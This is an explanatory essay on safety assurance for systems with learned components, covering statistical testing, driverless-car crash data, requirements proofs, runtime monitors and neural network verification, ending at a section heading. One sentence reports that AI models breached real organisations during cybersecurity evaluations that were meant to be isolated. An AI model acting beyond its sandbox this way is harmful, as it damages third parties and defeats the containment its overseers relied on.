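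The safety engineer Philip Koopman objects to bootstrapping that relies only on tests and accumulated experience. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020), which he wrote with Michael Wagner, describes a circular problem in which only large-scale deployment can resolve the uncertainty about a car's safety, but until it is resolved, no one can justify deployment by high confidence that the car is safe. Koopman and Wagner would add engineering rigour, a strong safety culture and feedback from the road. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, Koopman accepts bootstrapping when it starts from justified prior confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby concede his point that early users bear more risk than later ones, but consider this ethical as long as even the early risk is tolerable and operators keep reducing it.

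This reply makes the argument depend even more on θ. Without a well-founded prior, the first users are taking part in an experiment. A 4% chance of a catastrophic accident in the first year is also not obviously tolerable, so θ would have to be higher than 0.95 for the most serious failures. The table in Bishop and colleagues gives a θ of 0.99 for 99% confidence over ten times the past operation.

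The calculation also assumes that no failures occur. A single failure proves that the system had a fault, so the case for the next stage no longer holds. In aviation, investigators then look for the cause, and the regulator can order a correction or ground the fleet, as the US Federal Aviation Administration did with the 737 MAX. Finding and repairing faults can improve safety in the long run, even if some repairs are imperfect. However, Bishop and colleagues warn that repairs to a machine-learning system may make its failure rate go up and down without lasting improvement.

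### Why the prior is weak for a learned component

Strigini and Povyakalo suggest two ways to justify θ. An organisation might point to similar products it made by the same process that later proved free of faults. Or it might estimate how many faults such a product has before verification and what share verification catches. Neither is straightforward even for conventional software, because years without a failure do not prove that an earlier product had no faults. Rushby and colleagues proposed asking certifiers how many out of 100 systems that had met a given group of objectives would ever fail because of the flaws those objectives address. The resulting number would rest largely on expert judgement.

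It is hard even to start building this kind of prior confidence in a learned component. Nobody has a precise specification of every image that the camera network in the two-car example should handle. Its developers expect it to make some mistakes, so the probability that it has no faults is close to zero. Bishop and colleagues therefore do not expect substantial prior confidence for self-driving cars on public roads. They think it is more plausible for a mine or factory vehicle with a simple safety monitor, such as one that brakes when lidar detects a fixed obstacle.

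Instead of claiming that a system has no faults, a developer could make the weaker claim that its chance of failure is very probably below some small number q. For a short period of operation, this works almost as well. Bishop and colleagues consider a car that its developers believe, with 80% confidence, to have at most one accident per 100 million km. Even at that limit, the chance of an accident in the first million km would be only about 1%, so treating the car as fault-free would introduce little error.

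Over longer periods, the weaker claim limits what the calculation can show. If the developers have only justified a q of 10⁻³ per trip, the conservative calculation treats the car as no better than that, even after a billion trips without a mishap. To support a stronger claim, they need further evidence about the car's design or behaviour. Bishop and colleagues suggest proving some safety properties and simulating much more driving, though simulated miles are useful evidence only to the extent that the simulator resembles the road.

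Prior knowledge can still greatly reduce the testing needed, if someone can justify it. Bishop and colleagues report that, with 90% prior confidence that a car is a hundred times safer than the average driver, 69 million miles without a death would be enough for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as that driver. Without that prior confidence, it would take 275 million miles. But this is a strong belief to hold about a car before it has driven those miles.

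A simple guard may have a much better prior than the network it checks, which is a statistical argument for the dependability perspective. The two still need to be tested together, however. Bishop and colleagues note that nobody can measure a monitor's effectiveness without considering the particular car it monitors, because its effectiveness depends on whether it catches that car's mistakes.

### The operational profile as a model of the environment

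All these calculations assume that future driving will resemble the test driving. The operational profile describes the situations a system will meet in use and how often it will meet them, and statistical tests have to be random samples from it. For the two-car example, it would include the cars' speeds, the gaps between them, the weather, the state of the road and the kinds of vehicle ahead. The profile is therefore a model of the environment, but unlike the car's own world model, it is used by engineers to decide how much they can conclude from a test result.

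Suppose the camera network misjudges the distance to a low, flat trailer in one encounter out of a hundred and makes no other mistakes. On the test roads, one leading vehicle in a thousand is such a trailer, so the network misjudges the distance to one in 100,000 of the vehicles the car follows. Near a port, where one leading vehicle in 50 is such a trailer, the same car with the same software misjudges one in 5,000, which is twenty times the error rate on the test roads.

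Bloomfield and Rushby stress that the conditions for statistical testing are hard to satisfy, even for a modest target such as 10⁻³. The test equipment must reproduce the real environment, the profile must be accurate, and the engineers must sample from it properly and judge each outcome reliably. Bishop and colleagues add that summer tests are not a suitable sample for winter driving and that a single test car cannot cover all the regions where a future fleet will operate.

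Confidence that a system is fault-free depends less on the profile. If the camera network handled every vehicle correctly, it would not matter whether trailers were common or rare. Strigini and Povyakalo count this as an advantage because the claim can carry over to any new use of the product that involves the same range of situations. Engineers would still have to describe that range but would not need to know how often each situation occurs.

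Another assumption about the environment is that tests are independent. A hundred trips by a car on the same route in clear weather provide less evidence than a hundred independent trips, because success on one trip makes success on the next more likely. Salako and Muhammad report that even small departures from independence can significantly affect conservative predictions. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that a long enough series of successes can even reduce confidence in a reliability bound, if the assessor allows for correlation and takes the most pessimistic view the evidence permits. This is because the successes could also come from a system that falls slightly short of the bound but tends to succeed in long runs.

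### What driverless fleets have shown

Driverless taxis provide the strongest evidence that testing can reveal a good deal about systems with learned components. They have now driven far enough to allow statistical comparisons with human drivers, which do not require an understanding of the software. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a 2024 paper by Kusano and colleagues compared 7.1 million driverless miles by the operator Waymo with human benchmarks and found 80% fewer crashes with reported injuries per mile. Their 2025 follow-up covered 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash, and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Both papers appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*.

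The company has continued the comparison. Waymo's *Safety Impact* page covers 271.3 million driverless miles in five urban areas up to June 2026. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault:

| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

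The injury rate corresponds to about 182 crashes, compared with the 1,023 expected from the benchmark. If the benchmark is treated as exact, the 95% interval for the reduction is about 79% to 85%. For serious injuries, the published figures imply about three crashes instead of 58, and the same calculation gives an interval of about 85% to 99%. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain either difference.

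The benchmark involves some modelling. Waymo restricts it to passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars use, excluding freeways, and adjusts it for the parts of each city where they drive most. It also raises the count of human injury crashes, assuming that 32% are not reported to police. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction about 74%, so the finding that Waymo's rate is lower does not depend on it.

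Other sources support the same conclusion. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than for drivers of the latest cars with modern driver assistance. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports on an analysis of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is independent of Waymo. The Institute found 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police than for human drivers, but a higher rate in Austin, one of the four cities.

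Together, these studies strongly support the claim that Waymo's cars have been in far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers would have been on comparable streets. This conclusion doesn't require a formal model of the cars or the road. The studies also undermine any general claim that good evidence of a system's safety requires understanding the system in detail. But this evidence came from deployment. Waymo separately reviews each system's readiness before it goes on the road, so the record does not show that statistics alone could have justified the first driverless trip.

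Fatality rates are harder to establish. Even if none of Waymo's crashes had been fatal, 271.3 million miles would show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate was below about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. This is roughly the national average for human drivers, which also includes freeways and rural roads. Showing a rate of a tenth of that, or about one death per billion miles, would take about three billion miles without a death. Waymo's total grew by about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, and at that pace it would take more than 13 years to reach three billion. Bloomfield and Rushby think the public may demand cars that are 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers. They quote a former head of Volkswagen, who said that a tenfold reduction in Germany's roughly 3,200 annual traffic deaths would be nowhere near enough if driverless cars caused the remaining 320.

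New cities raise the question of the operational profile again. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Boyd and colleagues, 2026) reports that Waymo was open to the public in ten US cities by early 2026 and planned to start in London later in the year. Waymo's published comparisons cover only five areas, and some of those have little data. In the Atlanta area, the cars had driven 8.6 million miles without a serious-injury crash. At the human benchmark rate, only about 1.9 such crashes would be expected over that distance, so a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a 15% chance of having none. Anyone who expects the cars to do as well in London has to argue that London's traffic resembles the traffic they have already handled, or that the differences do not matter.

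A software update raises a similar problem even if the car stays in the same town. The fleet drove its 271.3 million miles over several years, and the latest version of the software may have driven only a small fraction of them. Bishop and colleagues would count the old miles towards a new version if its developers can show convincingly that the changes have not made the car less safe. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes extensions of conservative Bayesian inference that combine evidence from earlier operation with prior confidence in the changed system. That confidence has to come from knowledge of what the developers changed or from tests of the new version, not from the old version's crash record.

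## What a proof about a model says about the real system

Even a hundred million miles of driving only samples the situations a car may meet. A mathematical proof covers every situation that fits its assumptions, including those no test car has encountered. But the proof is about a model of the car and the road, so engineers need a reason to think that its conclusion also holds for the real car and road.

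### Environment, specification and requirement

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson worked out in the 1990s how a proof about a program can support a claim about the world. They separate the machine, the computer system that engineers will build, from the environment, the part of the world it should affect. In *The meaning of requirements*, Jackson (1997) places requirements entirely in the environment. Zave writes on her web page that for requirements "the environment is not the most important thing—it is the only thing". A specification gives programmers enough information to build the machine without knowing anything more about the environment.

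Engineers commonly write the scheme as

W, S ⊢ R

Here W stands for the assumptions about the environment, S for the specification and R for the requirement, and ⊢ means that R can be proved from the statements on its left. W describes the environment as it is regardless of the machine, and R describes the environment as people want the machine to make it. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course page based on Zave and Jackson's work, calls these the indicative and optative moods. An engineer who writes "the car stops within 25 m" has to make clear whether this is a fact about the brakes or a requirement for the controller to meet.

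For the two cars travelling at 20 m/s, the statements could be:

- **R:** The follower never runs into the leader.
- **S:** The controller keeps the reported gap at 20 m or more, and applies full braking within one second of the leader starting to brake.
- **W1:** The true gap is never smaller than the reported gap.
- **W2:** Full braking slows the follower by at least 8 m/s².
- **W3:** The leader cannot slow down by more than 8 m/s².

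The proof reuses the earlier stopping-distance calculation. Given W2 and W3, the follower needs at most 20 m more than the leader to stop, and S and W1 ensure that the true gap is at least that large. In the worst case the cars come to rest just touching, so a real design would add a margin.

Suppose it rains and both cars can brake at only 4 m/s². W2 is false, but the cars still do not collide, because both stopping distances double to 50 m and the follower still needs only the extra 20 m for its delay. They can collide if the rain affects them unequally. If the leader has reached a dry stretch of road and brakes at 8 m/s², while the follower is still on the wet part and manages only 4 m/s², the follower needs a gap of 45 m. Starting 20 m behind, it hits the leader at about 14 m/s (50 km/h). The proof is still valid, since R follows from W and S, but it does not apply to this car because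 W2 is false.

Axel van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, adds the condition that the statements be consistent with each other. Suppose an engineer extends W to icy roads and states that the follower can brake there at no more than 1 m/s², but forgets to remove W2. The two statements contradict each other. In ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, including R, so a proof tool could report success for a car that cannot stop.

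The words in the statements also need a link to real things. Zave and Jackson call this link a designation. "Gap" might mean the distance to the leader from the follower's front bumper or from its camera, perhaps 2 m further back. If the proof uses one meaning and the network's training data uses the other, the car may be 2 m closer to the leader than the proof assumes, even though every formula is correct.

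### When an assumption turns out to be false

In September 1993 an aircraft landed at Warsaw in a thunderstorm, and its computer-controlled brakes did not work for nine seconds. According to O'Reilly's *11.2 Reliability requirements*, a section of a software engineering textbook, the braking system had not recognised that the plane was on the ground. A safety feature also blocked reverse thrust, which would be disastrous in flight. The aircraft overran the runway, hit a bank of earth and burned. Investigators concluded that the braking software had met its specification.

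Van Lamsweerde, following Jackson, suggests that the design may have relied on a false statement in W, that the wheels turn if and only if the plane is moving along the runway. On a flooded runway, tyres can slide on a film of water without turning. An analysis from the University of Bielefeld reports that there was 3 mm of standing water and that the crew landed with one wing high, apparently following company practice for crosswinds, so that for some time only the right main wheel and the nose wheel touched the ground. One condition for releasing reverse thrust was that both main wheels were on the ground, so the weather probably undermined two assumptions during the same landing.

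Tests of AI systems rely on assumptions about their environment too. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations that were supposed to be isolated but were connected to real systems. Any argument that those tests were harmless would have depended on the assumption that they were isolated.

### Safe approximation

Engineers can make W more robust by assuming less. For example, they could assume only that the follower brakes at between 4 and 8 m/s², rather than always at 8 m/s² or more. This is the idea behind the safe approximation that Jha and colleagues require of a world model.

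For a state s and an action a, let Real(s, a) be the set of outcomes that could actually occur, and Model(s, a) the set of outcomes that the model allows. The model is a safe approximation if, for every state and action that the safety claim covers,

Real(s, a) ⊆ Model(s, a)

Let Bad be the set of harmful outcomes, such as collisions. If engineers prove that Model(s, a) contains nothing from Bad, then Real(s, a) contains nothing from Bad either, because Real(s, a) is a subset of Model(s, a). The same reasoning applies to a series of actions. After the first action, the real state is one of those the model allowed, so a proof that covers all of those states also covers whatever the car does next.

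This condition is stricter than the one Jha and colleagues state. They require only that actions shown to be safe in the model are safe in the world, so their model could leave out some harmless outcomes. But engineers can check the stricter condition directly against measurements. If the model allows braking between 4 and 8 m/s² and a test car brakes at 3 m/s², the model is not a safe approximation for the conditions of that test.

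The model must also start from the right state. If the camera network reports a gap of 30 m and its estimate can be off by 2 m in either direction, the proof has to cover every gap from 28 to 32 m.

Allowing for weaker brakes makes the required gap less practical. If the follower might brake at only 4 m/s² while the leader brakes at 8 m/s², the gap rises from 20 m to 45 m. With cars 5 m long, a lane of traffic at 20 m/s could carry 2,880 cars an hour with the smaller gap, but only 1,440 with the larger one. Other drivers would also move into the 45 m gaps, and the car would have to drop back each time. At the extreme, a model that allows every conceivable outcome is a safe approximation of any world, but it is useless because no action, including staying parked, is safe in it.

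Caution about one danger can create another, as when a car brakes with a lorry close behind. Jha and colleagues describe a car that gives a cyclist a wide berth. A simple lane-keeping function, whose model leaves out the cyclist, then overrides the manoeuvre and steers the car back.

### The objection that proof stops at the model

In 1960, an American early-warning system mistook the rising moon for a missile attack. In *The Limits of Correctness*, the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) asks whether a proof that the system was correct would have prevented this.

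Smith thinks it would not. Engineers design a system around a model of the problem, and a proof can show that the program fits the model. But we have no comparable theory of how the model fits the world, and every model leaves something out. If the designers had left the moon out of their model, they could have proved correct a program that reported the moon as missiles. In Zave and Jackson's terms, Smith doubts that a proof can ever establish W, or that R is what people really need.

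James Fetzer (1988), in *Program verification*, raised a different objection. He accepts that people can prove things about algorithms, because algorithms are logical structures, but a running program is part of a physical process. According to Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, Fetzer's basic point was that the program sits in the memory of a real machine and is not a mathematical object. For example, no proof about the text of a braking program can rule out a failing memory chip. Fetzer concluded that program verification could not, even in theory, be a completely reliable way to guarantee how programs perform.

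In 2000, Zave and Jackson, with Carl and Elsa Gunter, published a later version of their scheme that accounts for this concern by treating the program and the computer that runs it as separate items. Engineers have to show that the two together satisfy S, and they have to make the further assumption that the computer works as described.

Smith and Fetzer are right that a proof cannot guarantee what a physical system will do. But assurance does not require certainty, only confidence that failures are rare enough, and a proof can contribute to that. If R follows from W and S, a collision can happen only when some statement in W or S is false. Therefore

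P(R fails) ≤ P(W fails) + P(S fails)

If W1, W2, W3 and S are each false in at most one emergency stop in 10,000, then at most four in 10,000 end in a collision. This holds even if the assumptions tend to fail together, as they seem to have done at Warsaw. Doubt about the proof itself, such as a possible bug in the proof tool, adds another term to the sum. The proof shows that these four statements are enough to rule out a collision, so engineers can concentrate on finding out how often each one is false.

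Smith's objection is probably the more serious in practice. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that engineers can in principle check a program against its specification with perfect accuracy, but cannot judge as accurately whether the requirements are right. They say the assumptions about the environment are often the hardest and most fault-prone part of the project. In *Understanding*, Bloomfield (2026) thinks that proving software correct would still greatly increase confidence in it, but that people would then need to know whether the models behind the proof were valid and applicable.

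### Measuring and challenging the assumptions

One reply to Smith is that engineers can test W even though they cannot prove it. To show with 95% confidence that braking falls short of the assumed rate in fewer than one stop in 10,000, they need about 30,000 stops without a shortfall. At one stop a minute, this would take 500 hours on test tracks. Recording as many emergency stops in ordinary traffic would take far longer because they are rare. A proof can therefore replace a claim about rare accidents with claims about brakes and sensors that are easier to test. But the test stops must still represent the roads, tyres and weather of ordinary use, so the problem of the operational profile remains.

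Another reply is that once engineers have written an assumption down, anyone can challenge it. Paulson's example is that security proofs typically assume nobody can break the underlying encryption. He argues that somebody needs to examine each assumption, but not necessarily prove it formally. Cryptographers can attack the encryption while other people check the rest of the design.

Van Lamsweerde describes obstacle analysis, a systematic way to look for weak assumptions. His example is a controller that releases a car's handbrake when the driver wants to start. The controller cannot detect what the driver wants, so the designers assume that she presses the accelerator if and only if she wants to start, and that the engine speeds up if and only if she presses the accelerator. The controller therefore releases the handbrake when the engine speeds up.

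To question an assumption, the analyst negates it and asks what could make the negation true. For example, the engine could speed up without anyone pressing the accelerator, because switching on the air conditioning also raises the engine speed. On a hot day, the controller might therefore release the handbrake of a parked car. The analyst keeps breaking such causes down until experts can judge how likely and serious each one is. The designers can then change the rule to account for the air conditioning, or give the driver a button to release the brake.

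The same method works on W2. The follower might brake at less than 8 m/s² because of rain, worn tyres, gravel or a steep descent. The engineers could respond by requiring a larger gap, excluding wet roads from the ODD or making the car measure the available grip. The choice depends partly on the kind of assumption. Van Lamsweerde distinguishes laws of nature, hypotheses about the world and expectations about what people will do. The formula for stopping distance is a law of nature and holds everywhere, given the braking rate. The assumption that the road offers enough grip is a hypothesis, which may become false when the car moves to another region. The assumption that the owner replaces worn tyres is an expectation, which a manufacturer might support with reminders or inspections.

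Obstacle analysis makes omissions less likely, but it does not fully answer Smith's argument because it still depends on someone thinking of the obstacle. An analyst who never considers air conditioning will not find the handbrake problem, just as a designer might not think of the moon.

### Models that are true enough

Bloomfield takes a more philosophical approach, drawing on Catherine Elgin, who argues that understanding often rests on "felicitous falsehoods", simplifications that are not literally true but help people see what matters. The constant braking rate in the two-car proof is an example. In a real car, braking force builds up as pressure rises in the brakes and changes with the road surface. A model that included all of this would be harder to check, and it could hide the fact that the required gap depends mainly on the follower's delay when both cars brake equally well. Smith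 regards this kind of distortion as an unavoidable drawback of modelling, whereas Elgin sees leaving things out as part of what makes a model useful.

A simplified model still needs what Bloomfield calls a tether to reality. Elgin's example is a swatch in a fabric catalogue, which has a certain colour and texture and also stands for them. Test results can work the same way. A braking test on wet asphalt can stand for braking on wet roads, but even a thousand tests on a dry track cannot. Bloomfield uses the word "delusion" for an account that is consistent but has no such examples behind it.

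Bloomfield also draws on the philosopher Hannah Arendt's warning that people first try to fit unprecedented events into their existing ideas. For instance, engineers who trust their braking model might dismiss a reading of 3 m/s² as a sensor fault. He wants decision-makers to state which simplifications they rely on and what evidence would change their minds.

He describes this work as preliminary, and it gives no general test for when a model is true enough. For physical safety claims, safe approximation can fill part of this gap. The constant braking rate is true enough for the two-car proof if the real car always stops within the distance the model predicts. It may be far from true enough for other purposes, such as calculating how hard the seat belts will pull on the passengers.

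### Checking the model while the car drives

An assumption that held throughout testing can still fail later, so the car can also check its assumptions as it drives. Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer's *ModelPlex* (2016) describes how to derive such a check from a model that engineers have already proved safe. The check determines whether the model allows the change between two successive sets of measurements.

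Take a simple model of an emergency stop in which the car slows at a constant rate a, between 4 and 8 m/s², during each tenth of a second. The derivation has four steps:

1. Engineers write the model as a program that combines the controller's choices with the equations of motion. They prove that every run of this program from a permitted starting state is safe.
2. They name the measurements. Let v be the car's speed at the start of a tenth of a second, and v⁺ its speed at the end.
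3. They express the question in logic: does the model have a run that starts at v and ends at v⁺? In this case, the question is whether there is an a such that 4 ≤ a ≤ 8 and v⁺ = v − 0.1a.
4. They use proof rules to remove the equations of motion and any quantities that the car does not measure. Here this eliminates a and leaves

v − 0.8 ≤ v⁺ ≤ v − 0.4

The car can evaluate this inequality almost instantly. If its speed drops from 20 to 19.5 m/s, the change fits the model. If it drops only to 19.7 m/s, the car is braking at 3 m/s², and the check fails. The car then switches to a fallback, such as a more cautious controller. A full check would also cover the gap and the leader's speed.

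Because the derivation is itself a proof, engineers do not have to trust that someone translated the model into a check correctly. As long as every measured change passes the check, the sequence of measurements is a possible run of the verified model, and the safety proof covers it. The check partly answers Smith because it tests whether this model fits the road at this moment, for the quantities the model includes, though it does not provide a general theory of how models relate to the world.

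However, the check may fail too late to help. If an emergency stop shows that the follower, 45 m behind, can brake at only 3 m/s², the car is already too close, because it needed a gap of about 62 m. Mitsch and Platzer therefore also derive checks that are applied to the controller's decisions before the car carries them out. One version tests whether a decision would remain safe if the car's motion departed from the model by up to a stated amount. This gives earlier protection, but only against departures within that limit.

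The checks also depend on the sensor readings. If the camera network consistently places a low, flat trailer 15 m too far away, its successive readings may fit the model while the car gets dangerously close. ModelPlex can allow for measurement errors of a known maximum size, but someone has to justify that maximum.

### What standards require

Since 2011, two supplements to DO-178C, the main guidelines for aircraft software, have given detailed guidance on models in software development. One of them, DO-331, covers projects in which engineers express requirements or designs as models, often to generate code from them. It distinguishes models that specify what the software must do from models that describe its design, and does not let a single model serve both purposes. Every model must also trace back to requirements outside it. Otherwise, engineers could show only that the code matched an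 unchecked model.

The other supplement, DO-333, covers formal methods. It lets proofs replace some reviews and tests if the method is sound, meaning that it never declares a property true when it might be false. Engineers must describe and justify the assumptions behind each analysis, including those about the computer that will run the software, and must still test the software on that computer. This testing is a practical response to Fetzer because it involves the physical machine, which the proof cannot cover.

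Neither supplement deals with learned components, but newer documents do, in different ways. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a safety case but does not prescribe a particular technology. It also requires indicators that show during service whether the claims in the case still hold. For the two cars, one indicator could be how often braking falls below the rate assumed in W2. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It calls for safety requirements specific to the AI component, evidence about the data used to train and test it, an assurance argument and monitoring after release. As a publicly available specification, it has a lower status than a full international standard.

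In aviation, EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning builds on "learning assurance", a term the agency had used since 2020. Because developers cannot trace each weight in a network to a requirement, as they can with lines of conventional code, they must define the conditions in which the component will operate, show that the data represent those conditions, control the training process and give evidence that the network will perform well on new inputs. Draft guidelines from SAE International and EUROCAE (ARP6983 / ED-324) take a similar approach.

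For the camera network, evidence of this kind supports W1, the assumption that the true gap is never smaller than the reported one, but engineers cannot derive W1 from it. They could derive W1 from proofs about the network only if someone could say precisely what counts as a correct answer for each image. Until then, W1 is likely to contribute the largest term to the bound on the probability of a collision.

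## Verifying neural networks and the control loops that contain them

In the two-car proof, W1 is the assumption that the true gap is never smaller than the reported gap. Whether it holds depends on what a neural network does with a camera image. A trained network is a fixed mathematical function made of multiplications, additions and a few simple nonlinear steps, so engineers can try to prove properties of it directly. The tools for this have improved greatly since 2017. These proofs are most meaningful when the network's inputs are a few physical quantities. For camera networks, researchers have had to add a model of what the camera sees or of how perception goes wrong.

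### Proving a property of a single network

A verification question specifies a region of inputs X and a set of unwanted outputs Y. If f is the function that the network computes, the tool has to show that

x ∈ X ⟹ f(x) ∉ Y

The tool may prove this, find a counterexample (an input in X whose output is in Y), or run out of time.

Consider a tiny network that slows a car when it drifts from the centre of its lane. The input p is the car's offset in metres, with negative values to the left, and the network has two neurons:

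h₁ = max(0, p) and h₂ = max(0, −p)

A ReLU, a function very common in neural networks, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The output, y = h₁ + h₂, is the braking rate in m/s². The engineers want to prove that this rate is at most 1.5 m/s² for every offset between −1 and 1 m.

The simplest method, interval arithmetic, carries the range of possible values through the network one step at a time:

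1. p lies between −1 and 1, and so does −p.
2. h₁ and h₂ therefore each lie between 0 and 1.
3. y therefore lies between 0 and 2.

The upper bound of 2 is above 1.5, so this proof fails even though the property is true. The calculation does not account for both neurons depending on the same p, so it allows for a car that is 1 m to the left and 1 m to the right at the same time.

Splitting the problem into cases repairs the proof. If p is negative or zero, h₁ is zero and y is at most 1. If p is positive, h₂ is zero and y is again at most 1. But every neuron whose input could be on either side of zero doubles the number of cases, so a network with 300 neurons could have up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰.

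Bounding each neuron by a straight line instead of a constant also helps. For offsets between −1 and 1, h₁ is never above (1 + p)/2 and h₂ is never above (1 − p)/2. Adding these bounds cancels p and leaves y ≤ 1, which proves the property without splitting the problem into cases. Linear bounds are rarely this exact in a large network, so the leading tools calculate them, split the problem into cases if they are inconclusive, and calculate new bounds for each case. This procedure is called branch and bound.

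### Collision avoidance and the 2026 competition

The field's standard early test was ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An experimental version uses 45 neural networks with 300 neurons each. Each network takes five inputs describing the positions and speeds of two aircraft and scores five possible advisories, such as "clear of conflict" or a strong left turn. In 2017 researchers at Stanford published Reluplex, a solver that extends a standard algorithm for linear inequalities to networks with ReLUs and splits a neuron into cases only when necessary. They used it to check, for example, whether the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

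*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) notes that the original runs took from seconds to days, and that some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools answered all 186 ACAS Xu questions, with a limit of about two minutes for each. They proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in the other 47.

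The competition also covered much larger networks. These are some of the results for the winning tool, α,β-CROWN:

| Task | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Aircraft taxiing, with generated images | 203,000 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Distance to a car, with generated images | 0.5–68 million | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Photographs, VGGNet16 | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
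| Photographs, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Photographs, small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Across the main track, α,β-CROWN answered 3,164 of 3,373 questions, or 94%. A network's size alone does not determine how hard questions about it are. The tool answered every question about VGGNet16, though some allowed only a single pixel of the image to change. It failed to answer more than a third of the questions about the vision transformers, which have less than a thousandth as many parameters as VGGNet16. The organisers of several benchmarks had removed the easiest questions, so these percentages do not measure the share of ordinary images a tool could handle.

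Verification tools can be wrong too. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the judges counted as incorrect, and even the winner gave one. The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, gave none in 3,108 answers, although its developers had written it with an AI coding assistant in two months. But the judges can easily miss a false proof, because they accept any claimed proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer questions, including the 77 that α,β-CROWN could not answer. No competitor refuted any of these proofs, but this is weak support because the benchmark's designers had already removed most of the images with easy-to-find counterexamples.

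This matters for certification because DO-333 accepts proofs only from sound methods. Many tools also analyze a network as if its arithmetic were exact, while a computer rounds at every step. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that an answer very close to the limit can depend on the software that runs the network, which is a small example of Fetzer's complaint about physical machines. They hope eventually to require each tool to produce a proof that other software can check.

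Verification can also extend to the whole control loop if the controller receives a few numbers instead of an image. One benchmark in the competition merges a control policy, a model of the machine's motion and a "safety certificate" into a single network. The certificate is a learned function meant to identify a set of safe states that the machine will never leave. Of the benchmark's 12 certificates, the best tools proved six correct and refuted six. These networks have at most a few thousand parameters and between two and six inputs.

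### Why cameras are harder

For ACAS Xu, engineers can write down both the input region and the property, because distances, angles and speeds have a direct physical meaning. For W1, they would have to describe every image in which the car ahead is 15 m away, in any weather, at any time of day and for any kind of vehicle. A single pixel means almost nothing by itself, and no formula over pixel values defines "pedestrian" or "trailer". Engineers would hardly need to train a network if they had such a formula.

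*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) describes the same obstacle for aircraft, where someone would have to define all the images that look like a runway. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that there is still no established way to describe mathematically the range of real images a system might encounter.

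Researchers have therefore concentrated on a property they can write down. An adversarial example is an image altered slightly, often too little for a person to notice, to make a network give the wrong answer. A tool can try to rule out such examples near a given image by taking X to be all images in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a small amount, and Y to be every answer except the right one. If the proof succeeds, the network is robust around that image.

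Robustness is different from accuracy. A network that reports a gap of 30 m for every image is perfectly robust but useless. The network that places a low, flat trailer at 30 m instead of 15 m might give nearly the same wrong answer for every small variation of the image. A tool could then prove that the network was robust around that image, even though the car was about to hit the trailer.

Robust networks also tend to be less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe image classifiers trained to make robustness easier to prove. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, one of them classified 83.5% of the test images correctly. For 66.0% of the images, the tool could also prove that the answer would stay correct if each pixel changed by up to 2/255 of the brightness range (less than 1%). Another, trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255 (about 3%), classified 57.2% of the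 images correctly and was provably robust on 35.5%. Fog or a low sun can change an image by far more than either limit.

A proof of robustness is still useful against attackers and sensor noise. But it covers only images close to those engineers already have, while W1 concerns images that nobody has collected yet.

### The Verified AI programme

Sanjit Seshia, Dorsa Sadigh and Shankar Sastry, of the University of California, Berkeley, set out a research programme for such systems in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They identify five challenges: modelling the environment, specifying what the system should do, modelling components that learn, making the computations scale, and designing systems to be correct from the start.

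Seshia and colleagues put environment modelling first partly because of cases such as a car in rush-hour traffic, where it may be impossible even to list all the variables that matter, let alone every way the surroundings could behave. Engineers usually use a safe approximation instead. Other road users make modelling harder still, and researchers have modelled people as agents who might do anything within certain limits, or who act at random with certain probabilities. Seshia and colleagues want guarantees about how accurately such models predict what people do.

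*Trustworthy AI* (2020) expresses a similar idea in the notation of formal methods. A traditional proof shows M ⊨ P, meaning that system M has property P. For a system that interacts with its surroundings, engineers often add an explicit description of the environment, E, much as Zave and Jackson add W. Without E, a proof about a driving network would have to cover every possible grid of pixels, including random noise, and almost no useful property holds for all of them.

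The Berkeley approach also describes environments by meaningful features of a scene rather than pixel by pixel. *VERIFAI* (2019) presents a toolkit for analysing AI-based systems that works this way. An engineer might specify where the other cars are, for example, and leave a simulator to draw the image. The simulator then becomes part of E. But a simulator is usually too complicated to reason about mathematically, so anyone who wants a proof needs a simpler substitute for the camera.

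### A generative network in place of the camera

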